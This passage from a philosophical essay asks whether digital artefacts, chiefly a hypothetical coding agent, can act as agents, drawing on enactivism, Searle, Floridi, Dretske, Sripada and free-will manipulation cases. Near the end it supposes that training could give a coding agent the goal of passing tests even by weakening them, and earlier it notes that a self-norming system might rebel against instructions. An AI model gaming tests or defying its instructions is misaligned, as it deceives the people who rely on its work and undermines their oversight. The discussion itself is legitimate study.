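The claim about objectives is harder to assess because "pre-specified" can mean several things. People chose how to score the model's outputs in training, and the programmer asked for the bug to be fixed, but nobody specified the edit to the settings file. The claim is correct if it means that people supplied the general aim. But the bacterium did not choose its aim either. It got its aim from evolution and cannot revise it. An enactivist can reply that evolution explains how the bacterium came to be organised as it is, while its norms depend on what it needs now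 to stay alive. This is a good reply, but it relies on self-maintenance to separate the bacterium from the coding agent, because fixed objectives alone don't. Whether a goal that people supplied can become an artefact's own is a further question.

Formosa and colleagues add that current systems also lack the fuller autonomy of mature adults, who can examine and revise their values. They compare AI systems to people whose oppressive upbringing imposed their values on them. This comparison supports their case about full autonomy but not the one about basic agency, since people with such an upbringing still act. Formosa and colleagues leave open the possibility that future artefacts could have basic agency without being conscious.

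### Goals that have nothing to do with survival

A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food for a political cause. Her refusal is a clear case of action, even though it threatens her survival. If all norms came from an organism's need to stay alive, her refusal would seem to be a malfunction, like a tremor.

In a footnote, Jaeger explains most cases of self-sacrifice by the benefit to relatives or other members of the species, and remarks that human suicide takes considerable effort because it goes against a strong instinct. This explains why such behaviour is rare, but not how a person can deliberately act against her own survival if her norms come from survival.

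Tomczyk makes a similar point with milder examples: writing a book, watching a film and voting do not directly serve the body's goals. She suggests attributing these actions to the person, a higher-level system of mental processes with its own goals. Barandiaran and Almendros describe such a system, arguing that people are also a "mesh of habits", each of which persists because people exercise it and because other habits support it. For example, a philosopher works hard to get a sentence right because she thinks of herself as a philosopher, and writing well helps to maintain that identity. Similarly, the hunger striker may preserve her identity at the expense of her body.

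This reply saves the theory but removes the most obvious reason for thinking that agency requires a living body. Barandiaran and colleagues had already said in 2009 that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that networks of habits might have norms of their own. If so, software might have such a network too. Suppose a coding agent keeps notes on how to work, and the notes shape what it does, which leads it to write further notes. Ordinary notes are not precarious as habits are, because they stay in their file whether or not anything uses them. But an engineer could easily make the program delete any note that had not affected the agent's work for a month. Each working practice would then survive only if it was used, much like a habit.

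Few people would think that a deletion rule had made the coding agent a genuine agent. An enactivist could say that the notes must also regulate the agent's behaviour so as to preserve themselves, and that whole patterns of behaviour must be at risk, not just lines in a file. These requirements would be reasonable, but they concern how the software is organised and do not include metabolism.

### Would any stake in continuing be enough?

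A hypothetical program sells translations and uses the income to rent the computer it runs on. If it earns too little, the hosting company switches it off. It lowers its prices when customers leave and looks for cheaper computers when its costs rise. It doesn't metabolise, but its running and its selling depend on each other, and it regulates its dealings with the world in ways that keep both going. This is much closer to Barandiaran and colleagues' definition than the coding agent is.

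Jaeger would probably object that someone could keep a copy of the program and restart it. But something that can be restored still has a stake in what happens now. If doctors could restore a dead person from a stored copy, she would have less reason to fear traffic, but she would still be acting when she looked both ways before crossing the road. An enactivist might object that the programmer gave the program its aim of staying in business, but its need to earn comes from its situation and would exist even if nobody had intended it. The best objection is probably that the program does not produce itself. It pays for its computer, but other people wrote its code and built its hardware. That matters only if norms require a thing to produce itself, rather than just to depend on its own activity. The argument about the bacterium does not settle which they require, because the bacterium does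 both.

A self-maintaining robot would test the theory further. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger has very little at stake, because it can sit in a cupboard for a year without harm. If a robot instead found its own energy, made its own spare parts and would soon break down if it stopped, its charging and repair would depend on each other, as the definition requires. But Barandiaran and colleagues also hold that regulation must come from the system as a whole, and they count a component that follows a fixed norm regardless of the system's state as an outside constraint. A robot run by a central computer with unchangeable rules would therefore not qualify. The bacterium, however, also steers by means of a specialised subsystem. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that its metabolism influences that subsystem, and they leave open what to say about reflexes that serve an organism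 but work independently of the rest of it. By the same standard, the robot might qualify if its rules changed with the condition of its body.

Jaeger sets a stricter condition, that the robot's software generate its own hardware according to its own goals. This would take a different kind of computer and far more flexible materials than engineers now have. He thinks an artificial agent is more likely to come from a biological laboratory. Tomczyk expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone built one, would function just like a living organism without being alive in the biological sense. So even writers who accept the enactivist account of agency disagree about whether only living things can act, though they agree that agents must maintain themselves.

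That claim also needs support, because there are other accounts of where norms come from. Butlin traces standards of success to a system's history of learning, while Barandiaran and colleagues trace them to its present organisation. A duplicate bacterium formed by chance would therefore meet their 2009 definition immediately, despite having no history. Enactivists can explain clearly why sugar is good for a bacterium, but that doesn't show that norms can arise in no other way. They exclude Butlin's account mainly because they think a standard acquired in training does not matter to the system that has it. Anyone who thinks a goal can guide a system without mattering to it will not find this reason decisive.

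Barandiaran and Almendros do not rule out that a genuinely digital form of agency will emerge, but they think it would require a different organisation, not just larger models. They also suggest that current models' lack of agency may be a useful safety feature, because a system that created its own norms could rebel against other people's instructions as well as adopt them as its own.

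## Whether action requires understanding or consciousness

Many people who think that machines only seem to act have a simpler reason than the enactivists'. The coding agent, they say, has no idea what an invoice is and feels nothing when the tests pass, so it can't really be doing anything. The argument has two premises:

1. Nothing acts unless it understands what it is dealing with, has conscious experience and is aware of what it is doing.
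2. Digital artefacts have none of these.
3. Therefore digital artefacts do not act, though they may seem to.

The first premise combines three claims. The understanding claim is that an agent must grasp what its words, files or surroundings mean. The experience claim is that an agent must be phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. The awareness claim is that an agent must know, as it acts, what it is doing. Anscombe held something close to the awareness claim, since she thought a person rejects the question "Why?" by truthfully answering "I wasn't aware I was doing that".

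A driver who is thinking about dinner has experiences and understands roads, but she may not be aware that she has just changed gear. A newborn baby presumably has experiences but understands almost nothing. Experience, understanding and awareness of what one is doing are therefore different things, and an argument that action requires one of them is not automatically an argument that it requires the others.

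### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined that he was locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book and follows its rules to choose which shapes to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle knew no Chinese, so he would not understand the questions or his answers. Yet he would be doing everything a computer does when it runs the same rules as a program. He concluded that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding.

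The man in the room does act, because he deliberately looks up shapes and copies them out. In Davidson's terms, his behaviour is intentional under the description "copying what the book prescribes" but not under "answering a question about restaurants". If a computer is like him in this respect, it does not intentionally answer questions either. But to show that it performs no intentional actions at all, Searle also has to deny that it has anything like the man's intention to follow the rules. He did deny this, because he thought that a program alone gives a system no beliefs, desires or intentions about anything. The argument against artificial action depends on this broader claim and not on the failure to understand Chinese, since a dog can fetch a stick without understanding Chinese.

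The systems reply is that the man is only one part of the room, as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the book, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two sets of beliefs. For example, the memorised system, asked in Chinese about its favourite food, might name a dish that Searle has never tasted. The dispute is over whether people who run a system must be able to notice what it understands. If they don't have to, the fact that the processor doesn't understand invoices doesn't show that the coding agent as a whole has no reasons for its edits.

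The robot reply is that the symbols mean nothing to the room because nothing connects them with the world. If the program controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for a hamburger could be connected with hamburgers. Searle replied that, without his knowing it, some of the characters he receives might come from a camera and some that he hands back might drive motors. He thought people would stop crediting the robot with beliefs once they knew that it moved because of its wiring and its program. But people also move because of their wiring. Searle thought that brains have causal powers that programs lack, though he did not say which ones.

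He also remarked that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for a mind, since the reply adds causal links to the world. This is a fair objection to the view that minds are just programs, but a defender of artificial agency need not hold that view. The coding agent has some of these links, because the words "test failed" enter its text when a test fails, and its commands change real files. The dispute over original and derived intentionality is about whether such links give its states a meaning of their own or only one borrowed from people.

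Khazaei (2026), in *The Challenge of Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "quasi-agent" for a system that behaves like an agent in stable and complex ways but has no intentionality of its own and is not a subject. Khazaei draws partly on the Persian philosopher Mullā Ṣadrā, for whom agency is a way of existing that involves being present to oneself, so no amount of behaviour could constitute agency. The category matches what many people believe about language models, but it leaves open whether a quasi-agent's edit to a settings file is an action.

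### Himma on mental states and accountability

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma defines agents as intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs are agents, but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act. He allows that a highly sophisticated computer would be an artificial agent if it met the criteria for agency.

He brings in consciousness when he discusses moral agency, which is being accountable for one's behaviour. Moral agency requires the capacity to choose one's acts freely and knowledge of right and wrong, and he finds it reasonable to think that both presuppose consciousness. His main reason is that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame.

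This is a reason to think that accountability requires experience, but not that action does. Himma's own example shows that action and accountability are distinct, since dogs act but are not morally accountable. Dogs are almost certainly conscious, though, so they are not an example of action without experience. To extend Himma's conclusion to all agency, one has to show that intentional states themselves require consciousness.

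### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders defined agents without reference to mental states in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). On their account, an agent is interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without a direct external stimulus) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to describe.

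In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built a machine from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It shows how the level of description affects the verdict on agency. Each box stood for a board position and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made that move. After a win he added beads of the colours he had drawn, and after a loss he took beads away. If a box holds four beads in each of three colours, each move has a probability of 4/12, or about 0.33. If the operator adds three beads of the drawn colour after a win, the probability of that move rises to 7/15, or about 0.47.

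With the operator counted as part of the machine, the criteria give different results at three levels:

| What the observer describes | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moves in a single game | Yes | Yes, because the draw of a bead settles the move | No, because the probabilities stay the same | No |
| The moves over many games | Yes | Yes | Yes, because results change how it plays | Yes |
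| The beads and the rule for adding and removing them | Yes | Yes | No, because the rule never changes | No |

Agency disappears at a detailed level of description for people as well as machines. An observer who described a person only as particles obeying fixed laws would find nothing adaptable. Floridi and Sanders think observers should choose a level that suits their purpose and state which they chose.

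Floridi and Sanders's criteria are useful because people can apply them without first settling what a system understands. But a follower of Searle will say that the criteria describe something other than agency, since the matchbox machine qualifies as an agent at one level of abstraction and hardly anyone thinks that matchboxes want to win. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) agrees with Floridi and Sanders that moral agents need not be conscious, but calls views like theirs highly revisionary and argues from stricter criteria.

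### Agency without intelligence

Floridi later extended this view to language models in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), where he writes that people have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". He thinks that language models process the form of texts, not their meaning, and that they neither reason nor understand. He still counts them as agents because they can learn to do better, whereas a sea wave affects the world but can't learn to affect it differently. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, he also holds that AI systems act without intention.

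Floridi and Searle therefore describe the machine in much the same way but disagree about what acting requires. If Floridi is right that AI systems have no intentions, then on the standard theory they do not perform intentional actions. What he calls "agency" is then closer to minimal agency, and a sceptic could accept it without conceding much.

The thesis also depends on what "intelligence" means. Striano points out in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether the ability to solve problems counts as intelligence depends on whether the definition includes understanding. Floridi cites models' mistakes as part of his evidence that they do not understand. For example, ChatGPT gave a foolish answer when he asked it for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, though he notes that it had since stopped doing so. If such mistakes are evidence against understanding, their disappearance must be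 some evidence for it. The belief-like states that researchers have found inside models are better evidence, because they concern how a model produces its answers.

van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects the thesis for a different reason. She argues that a chatbot doesn't produce meaningful text alone. A person has to write a suitable prompt, judge the answer and correct it, so the text comes from a collaboration in which the human partner supplies understanding. If the agent is the person and the model together, nobody has separated agency from intelligence.

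This reasonably described how people used chatbots in 2023, but it fits the coding agent less well. The programmer understood her request, but nobody with understanding supervised the edit to the settings file. Unlike an essay, the result does not need an intelligent reader. The program prints a different month whether or not anyone looks at it, although people still decide which month is correct.

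Van Lier also thinks that Floridi and Sanders use "agent" too broadly. She quotes their remark that, on their most general definition, a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake, since both bring about changes. The requirement of adaptability rules out the earthquake, but van Lier thinks an agent must also be an entity that things can be "up to". Such an entity follows stable patterns of behaviour but can always depart from them. A man who drinks tea every morning may make coffee today, and he himself settles which he makes.

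A language model's probabilities resemble a stable pattern, and drawing tokens at random allows departures from it. Van Lier leaves open whether this is enough, and asks whether a model could choose not to respond. The coding agent can at least stop without making an edit, but Keshet's objection that a random draw is not a choice still applies. Van Lier requires control, which a random draw lacks, but does not mention experience.

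### What people do without noticing

Van Lier observes that people do many things automatically, such as walking while they think about something else. Semler similarly notes that drivers are often unaware of each press of the brake. If these are actions, an agent need not be aware of everything it does.

A weaker version of the awareness claim is still plausible. The driver could say what she was doing if someone asked, and she would notice if the brake failed. A sleepwalker who unlocks the front door may be unable to say what she is doing or notice if something goes wrong, and many people hesitate to call this her action. The reason may be that she is not conscious. But her behaviour is also not guided by the rest of what she knows and wants, since she unlocks the door even though it is January and she is in her nightclothes.

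Semler distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. A state is access conscious if its content is available for memory, reasoning and other mental processes, whether or not it feels like anything. The driver's knowledge of the road is available in this way, while much of the sleepwalker's knowledge seems not to be. An imagined "zombie", a being that works exactly as a person does but has no experience, would have only access consciousness. Semler holds that moral agency requires access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness.

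If the awareness claim concerns access, engineers can test whether an artefact satisfies it. They could interrupt the coding agent, ask which files it has changed and why, and compare the answer with the files. They could then remove the settings file from its record and see whether it later overwrites its own edit. An agent that used the record to avoid conflicting changes would have a limited form of access to what it was doing, whereas a thermostat has none.

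None of these examples proves that a being with no experience could act. The driver is conscious, even if she doesn't notice her foot. Semler recognises this difficulty and distinguishes exercising agency on one occasion from having the capacity for it. To show that the capacity does not require experience, she examines the mental states that the standard theory requires.

One of her examples is Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich. Kaitlyn may not think about the belief at all, and there is nothing it is like to have it. Another is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard and share what she knows. Thea may feel fulfilled afterwards, but not while she wants the marker. Similarly, a person can intend to raise her arm without any special feeling of intending.

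In later work, Searle answered examples like Kaitlyn's by arguing that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Kaitlyn's belief qualifies because she can call it to mind, while a state in a system that is never conscious would not. This is a better defence of the experience claim than pointing out that most familiar agents are conscious. However, Kaitlyn packs her passport because of what she believes and how the belief combines with her plans. Her ability to bring the belief to consciousness adds nothing to this explanation. Searle needs a reason why that ability should determine whether her packing is an action.

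Semler's case is harder to make for desire. A critic can accept that wanting a marker doesn't feel like anything but still argue that a chain of desires must end in something the agent would enjoy or suffer. Otherwise, the critic may say, no outcome would matter to the agent and it would have no reason to want anything. Semler's example shows that a particular desire need not be a feeling, but it doesn't show that a being without feelings could have ultimate aims.

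### Firms as agents

Economists explain a firm's actions by its beliefs and goals, though hardly anyone thinks a firm has experiences. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List applies the same argument from explanation to firms, courts and states as to artefacts, and provisionally concludes that they really are agents. He also suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is made of people.

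The obvious objection is that saying "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what its managers intend. List replies that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. Suppose that three directors will build a factory only if the site is safe, demand is high and the loan is affordable. They vote on each condition separately:

| | Site safe? | Demand high? | Loan affordable? | Build? |
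|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each condition gets two of the three votes, so the firm builds the factory under its rules. But every director thinks one of the conditions is not met. Nobody believes that all three are met, even though that judgement explains the firm's action.

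This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the beliefs behind an action must belong to a conscious subject. It also makes the systems reply to Searle more plausible, because a firm can act on a judgement that none of the people who carry out its procedures share. But a firm contains conscious people, as Semler notes, and someone could argue that it has agency only because of them. The directors' votes express conscious judgements, even if the combined result doesn't. If firms really are agents, they show that an agent need not have experiences of its own, but they don't show that action could occur where nobody has any experience.

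### If nobody can tell whether artefacts are conscious

List doubts that current AI systems are conscious, because he thinks consciousness requires tightly integrated processing with massive internal feedback, as in the mammalian cortex. He presents this as an empirical claim, and it relies on theories of consciousness that other scientists dispute. If experts cannot agree on a theory, they may stay uncertain whether artefacts are conscious for a long time.

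That uncertainty weakens the argument from consciousness without refuting it. Let r be the probability that action requires experience, and c the probability that a certain artefact has experience. If the two are independent, the probability that the artefact fails to act for this reason is

r × (1 − c).

A sceptic who is 90% sure that the coding agent feels nothing, but only 50% sure that action requires feeling, should be 45% confident in the argument (0.9 × 0.5). Even if the sceptic were certain that the agent feels nothing, this would rise only to 50%. Even if the argument fails, what the coding agent does might not count as action for some other reason, such as its having no stable goals.

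Dung avoids the problem by defining agency without reference to consciousness. Otherwise, he argues, it would be as hard to agree on which systems are agents as on which are conscious. This is a good practical reason to adopt his definition, but it doesn't show that action is possible without consciousness. Dung accepts that some forms of agency may require consciousness as a matter of natural law.

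The argument from consciousness could also be reversed. Suppose scientists found that only conscious beings can make flexible plans over long periods and revise their own reasons. If an artefact could do both, they would have evidence that it was conscious. They would need separate evidence that it had no experience to conclude that it was only pretending to plan.

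## Whether goals given by people can be an artefact's own

Suppose that the coding agent did have experiences and did understand invoices. It would still be fixing the bug because a programmer had asked it to, and it would rely on dispositions that a company had trained into it. Many people conclude that anything it does, it does only through them. This is the central argument for conditioned agency:

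1. An artefact's goals come from the people who make it and use it.
2. Agency of one's own requires goals of one's own.
3. Therefore an artefact has no agency of its own.

The conclusion needs the further premise that a goal from someone else cannot be one's own. That premise is false as a general rule. A woman may have taken up the violin because her father insisted, but after forty years in an orchestra the goal of playing well is her own. Anyone who uses the argument has to explain why artefacts are different.

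### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known early version of the first premise in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed to take instructions from punched cards. In the last note, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers and wrote, "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

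Lovelace thought the engine could produce results that people did not already have, using a procedure that came from people. Her example was the motion of the Moon, which astronomers described with a formula containing about 295 coefficients. Different astronomers had calculated these numbers, and their results agreed exactly for only 101 of them. For fourteen, they disagreed even on whether the number was positive or negative. Lovelace thought the engine would remove the errors of calculation, because people need to know only the steps, not the answer.

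The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) treats Lovelace's remark as an insight about originality. But being original is different from having one's own goals. A chess program can play a move nobody has seen before while pursuing an aim its programmers chose. A commuter who catches the same train every morning does nothing original but still acts for her own reasons.

The mathematician Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the claim that a machine can never surprise people, and answered that machines often surprised him. Someone can know a machine's rules without knowing everything that follows from them. This is a good answer about surprise, but it leaves open whose goals the machine pursues.

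His other reply concerned learning. He compared an idea given to a machine with a neutron entering a pile of uranium. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough pile it grows and spreads. Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, and he expected its teacher often to know little about what was going on inside. He also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, and suggested a comparison with the United States Constitution, presumably because ordinary laws change while the constitution stays in force.

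The coding agent is a machine of roughly this kind. Nobody knows how to write step-by-step instructions for repairing an arbitrary program, but engineers know how to specify the training that produces a model that can do it. Lovelace's description therefore fits the training algorithm but not the edit to the settings file.

### Hew's chain of suppliers

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, uses this remaining human contribution to test whether an artefact deserves praise or blame for what it does. The test traces the artefact's rules to whatever supplied them, then traces the rules of that source to their own source, and so on. There may be several such chains, because a system can get its rules from several places. If every chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the artefact deserves neither praise nor blame,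 and those humans are responsible.

A mousetrap fails the test at the first step because people decided how it would respond to pressure on the trigger. In a learning system, experience changes the rules that turn inputs into outputs, but the system fails at the next step because the program that makes those changes stays as its programmers wrote it. An evolutionary computing program generates many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and varies them, but Hew says it fails too, because a programmer wrote the rules for keeping and varying. Neural networks also fail if people train them.

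To stop depending on people for its rules, a system would have to rewrite the mechanism that supplies them, so that it became their source. Hew credits Turing with a similar idea from 1947, a machine that alters its instructions until nobody can recognise the originals. Hew thinks no foreseeable technology could do this. A coding agent that rewrote the program used to train its successor would come closer than any of Hew's examples, though people would presumably still have set it the task.

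Hew's test is for whether an agent deserves praise or blame. Hew counts anything that can act in the world as an agent, so an artefact that fails the test may still be one. Using the test against artificial agency in general would require showing that people pass it for a reason relevant to acting.

It is hard to see what that reason would be. Hew lets adults in their right minds pass by counting them among the suppliers of their own rules. But a newborn baby has supplied none of her rules, and her brain's learning mechanisms came from her genes. If an adult helps to supply her own rules because her earlier choices shaped her later habits, then a system that learns from the results of its own outputs does something similar. Hew would reply that the system's learning program never changes, but the basic mechanisms of learning in a person's brain may not change much either. The difference is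 that the artefact's rules trace back to other people, while the baby's trace back through her parents to evolution.

Hew's answer to another objection suggests that this difference may not affect what a thing can do. The objection is that if a person builds a machine that builds a machine, and so on for thousands of generations, the person's responsibility may fade along the way. Hew replies that a mousetrap at the end of such a line is no different from one made by hand, so it cannot have become any more praiseworthy. By the same reasoning, a machine identical to the coding agent but without human makers could do exactly what the coding agent can. Its history would change whom to blame for its mistakes, but it is less clear that it would change whether the machine acts.

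### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers often state the argument in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something or directed at it, as a belief can be about the weather or a desire directed at a holiday. The word "rain" is about rain only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is called derived. A person's thought that it is raining does not seem to get its meaning from anyone else, so its intentionality is called original. Similarly, a corkscrew is for opening bottles only because people made it and use it for that. If an artefact's goals are like the corkscrew's purpose, it has them only because of people.

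Dennett's example of derived intentionality is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state that lets the customer choose a drink. Its owner then sends it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. The state used to mean that a quarter had gone in. It now means that the local coin has, so it is a mistake if a quarter triggers it. The machine is the same, but its owner's purposes have changed, and those purposes determine what counts as a mistake.

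Dennett then asked, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), what happens to derived intentionality in a much more capable machine. Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has a capsule that can keep her body in hibernation until then. She could install it in one place, with supplies of power and coolant, but it could not move if a river flooded or someone built a road through the site. She decides to put the capsule inside a robot that can move to safety and find its own energy.

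The robot has to manage for centuries without her. It will meet dangers that she cannot foresee and other robots that compete for the same energy. It must predict what they will do, decide whether to cooperate with them, and set itself new goals as its situation changes. Some of these goals may take decades to reach, and some may be bad for the sleeper, since another robot might persuade hers to give up its mission.

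If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's plans have their meaning and purpose only because the sleeper wanted to survive. Dennett replied that human beings are in the same position. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of their genes. People's ability to form goals exists because it helped genes to persist, just as the robot's exists because it helps the sleeper. Dennett concluded that human purposes are also derived, and that derived purposes can still be real.

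Critics of the comparison, such as Jerry Fodor, reply that natural selection has no mind, and so has no intentions to pass on. The sleeper intended the robot to protect her, but nobody intended people to spread their genes. Human purposes therefore cannot be derived in the way the corkscrew's is, even though evolution explains why people have them.

The critics are right about natural selection, but their reply creates a problem for the argument for conditioned agency. If evolution, which has no intentions, gave organisms real purposes, then a mindless process can produce purposes, and a training algorithm is also a mindless process. The difference is that people with intentions started the training, so a defender of conditioned agency has to claim that their involvement prevents the result from having purposes of its own. But if biologists discovered that aliens had designed the first human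 genome so that people would look after the forests, nobody would conclude that people had never really wanted food.

The drinks machine lacks purposes because it does nothing with its state except release a drink, not because it has makers. Accepting the wrong coin doesn't set back any project of the machine's. The robot, however, uses its states to pursue a goal. If it mistakes a dry riverbed for a source of power, it fails to recharge and has to look elsewhere. That is a mistake by the standard of what it is pursuing, whatever anyone else now wants. The sleeper explains why the robot has this goal, but she does not have to be awake, or even alive, for the robot to be mistaken.

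### What learning adds

Dretske tried to explain what makes behaviour a system's own even though everything about the system has outside causes. He distinguished the triggering cause of behaviour, which explains why it happens now, from the structuring cause, which explains why the system responds in this way. When a room gets cold and the heating comes on, the cold is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that someone connected the thermostat to the heating.

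Learning changes the structuring cause. Dretske's bird pecks at red pellets because of what its visual state indicated when it was learning, not because someone wired it to. Dretske therefore counts the pecking as the bird's own behaviour.

He applied the same standard to living things. Butlin reports that one of his examples was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have an internal state that corresponds to the season, but evolution connected that state to the colour change, so in his view the plant does not act. Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why the connection must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. The objection is strong if learning is supposed to be free from outside influence, because, as Butlin notes, every real capacity to learn is itself a product of natural selection or design.

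Dretske has a better answer if learning matters because it changes what explains the behaviour. The installer's beliefs explain why a thermostat is connected as it is, whereas how things went for the bird explains what it learns. A learning mechanism can change the explanation in this way even if the mechanism came from elsewhere. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks. Machine learning has made the claim very hard to defend.

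AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, shows what learning can and cannot make a system's own. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game but no human games or advice. A neural network takes a position and gives each move a probability, p, and the position a value, v, which estimates the final result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search through possible continuations uses these numbers to work out better move probabilities, π. The system plays against itself in this way, and after each game the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

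(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the actual result and the sum runs over the available moves. (The full formula also penalises large parameters.) If the network gave a position the value 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. If it had given the position −0.5, the term would be only 0.25. Training therefore lowers the values of positions that tend to lead to defeat, and later searches avoid them.

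The network's internal states thus come to influence its moves through their connection with winning and losing, much as the bird's visual state came to control its pecking. Chai and Railton use AlphaZero to answer the old claim that programs can yield only what people build or feed into them. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, and former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote that the machine had become the expert on chess.

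Yet AlphaZero did not choose to play chess or decide that winning was better than losing. If its programmers had reversed the sign of z, the same algorithm would have learned to lose with equal skill. People supplied the final goal, but the system learned nearly everything about how to reach it from its own play. Similarly, the bird learned where to find food but did not choose to like the taste. Dretske's proposal would still count pecking as the bird's own behaviour, so a fixed final goal cannot by itself prevent AlphaZero's moves from being its own.

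### Goals that reinforcement learning cannot change

Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* examines how fixed a learner's final goals are. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that assigns an amount of reward to each outcome. A designer or biology has to supply this function before learning starts, and it determines what the system seeks for its own sake.

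Suppose the reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The system might choose grapes by accident or because it has not learned which path leads to the cheese, but otherwise it will choose cheese. It cannot learn to prefer grapes, because learning improves its actions as measured by the reward function. Sripada points out that this holds for machine learning in general, since a system needs some measure of success before it can learn and cannot learn that measure by the same process.

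He considers several possible solutions. A more complicated environment gives the system more ways to get cheese. Adding randomness to its choices makes it less predictable but gives it no new reason to choose grapes. It could learn its reward function using a second, higher one, but then someone has to set the higher one. Designers could also reward it for doing whatever morality requires and leave it to work out what that is. This would help only a system whose designers happened to choose that reward. Another system might be rewarded for serving its selfish interests, and then even a perfect grasp of morality would not motivate it to act morally.

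Sripada concludes that systems of this kind are not morally responsible for what they do. He thinks the same would be true of people if human minds work by reinforcement learning, which he considers plausible but unproven. But he calls these systems agents throughout, and describes them as planning, deliberating and choosing. On his view, fixed final goals rule out moral responsibility but not agency.

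Fixed foundations can also produce goals that nobody supplied. Sripada gives the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. A child may be disposed from birth to enjoy displays of athleticism and the company of his father and friends. He experiences both while watching the Lions, and the team's success eventually becomes rewarding in itself. His genes contain nothing about the Lions, and the goal comes from his general dispositions and where he happened to grow up.

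Training can similarly give an artefact a goal that its makers did not intend. The company behind the coding agent wants programs that work, but it may have scored the model by whether tests passed. Training might then produce a model that pursues passing tests, even by weakening them. This goal comes from people in the sense that they caused it, but nobody had it or wanted the system to have it. The first premise of the argument for conditioned agency is therefore true if "come from" means "have their causes in", but false if it means "pass on the intentions of". A goal must come from people in the second sense to be derived in the way that a corkscrew's purpose is.

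Sripada's argument applies less directly to a deployed model, which no longer receives rewards. The coding agent might take from its instructions a new goal that would have earned little reward in training. But it would do so because training had made it responsive to instructions, and it did not choose to be responsive.

### People with implanted goals

Philosophers who write about free will have long discussed people whose goals someone else has arranged. Derk Pereboom's four cases all concern Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for his own advantage. Plum reasons about what to do, acts on his own desires without compulsion, and is generally able to adjust his behaviour to moral reasons. The cases differ only in how he came to reason selfishly on this occasion:

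1. Neuroscientists manipulate his brain at the time, by remote control.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly in situations like this one.
3. His family and community trained him strictly in early childhood to reason in this way.
4. He grew up normally in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything.

Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. If he is right, nobody is responsible for anything in a deterministic world. Defenders of responsibility either find a relevant difference between the cases or accept that even a manipulated Plum can be responsible.

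In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, the manipulator intervenes only once. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic world and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses the laws of nature and the present state of the world to work out how to assemble a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She makes the egg, and Ernie grows up with excellent self-control, thinks carefully about what to do, and after thirty years does what Diana planned. If Ernie is not responsible for what he does, and is no less free than people in that world whose parents conceived them in the usual way, then nobody in that world is responsible for what they do.

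Both arguments depend on the premise that their subjects act. The question of whether Plum is to blame for killing White arises only if he killed her, so Pereboom's case would not work if Plum had merely twitched. Likewise, Diana's plan works only because Ernie deliberates and then acts. If people still act when someone else has implanted their goals, then implanting goals does not remove agency, though it may remove responsibility.

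Plum and Ernie are human beings with all the ordinary human capacities, so their cases show only that implanted goals do not remove agency that would otherwise exist. They do not show that the coding agent meets the other requirements for agency. Someone who thinks it has no beliefs, or that nothing matters to it, can accept everything about Ernie and still deny that the coding agent acts, but can no longer base that denial on the origin of its goals.

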